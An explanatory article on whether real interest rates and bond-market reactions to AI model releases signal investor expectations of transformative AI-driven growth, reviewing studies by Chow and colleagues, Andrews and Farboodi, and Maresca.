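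Higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth, but the relationship is not very precise. Chow and colleagues find it in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, but these countries have had inflation-linked bonds for only a few decades, so there are few separate ten-year periods to compare. Chow and colleagues also find similar results using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. Some earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship.

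Low rates are also weaker evidence against a boom when investors think it is possible but unlikely. Suppose growth stays at 2% for three years and then either remains there or jumps to 15% for seven years. If investors were certain of the jump, the 10-year rate under the formula would rise from 3% to about 12%. If they saw a 10% chance of it, the rate would rise only to about 3.6%, and with a 20% chance, to about 4.3%. Heavy government borrowing or changes in how much people save for retirement could easily hide a change of that size.

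### How bond markets react to new AI models

If better AI makes investors expect faster growth, interest rates should rise when a company releases an impressive model. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the opposite. They looked at US government bond yields around the dates of 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

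Andrews and Farboodi separated good from bad news about AI progress by checking whether the median forecast date for general AI on the website Metaculus moved earlier or later around each release. Yields fell mainly when the date moved earlier. The pattern remained when they left out any one, two or three releases and when they allowed for other economic news. However, the sample has only 30 release dates, and yields seem to have started falling before the releases, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some models.

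In the simplest model, this would mean that each release made investors expect annual consumption growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower, or consider a disaster or an age of abundance slightly less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors expect faster growth. AI might make the owners of AI companies rich while most other people fear for their income and buy safe bonds. Wealthy owners might also save much of what they gain, which would push interest rates down. Or investors might expect faster growth to improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer.

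In Caleb Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. But Maresca had earlier found, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), that the prospect of transformative AI would raise interest rates. In that model, a household's share of the income from AI depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates in these models depends on who is likely to gain from it.

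Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection about inequality and think it is exaggerated. Wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, so if they expected to become vastly richer, they would want to spend some of that money early, which would push interest rates up. Economy-wide growth of 30% would also be hard to achieve without benefiting most people.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different problem, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth meant only more of the same goods, people would have little reason to save for the future. But if they expected AI to produce a treatment that added ten healthy years to their lives, they might save more to afford it.

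Even without these problems, interest rates would be least informative about the years before 2030. Over two or three years, real rates depend heavily on central banks' efforts to control inflation, and a rise can slow growth. Chow and colleagues therefore rely on long-term bonds, but a 10-year bond bought at the end of 2026 matures at the end of 2036. A rise in its yield could mean that investors expected a boom in 2029 or, just as well, in 2034.
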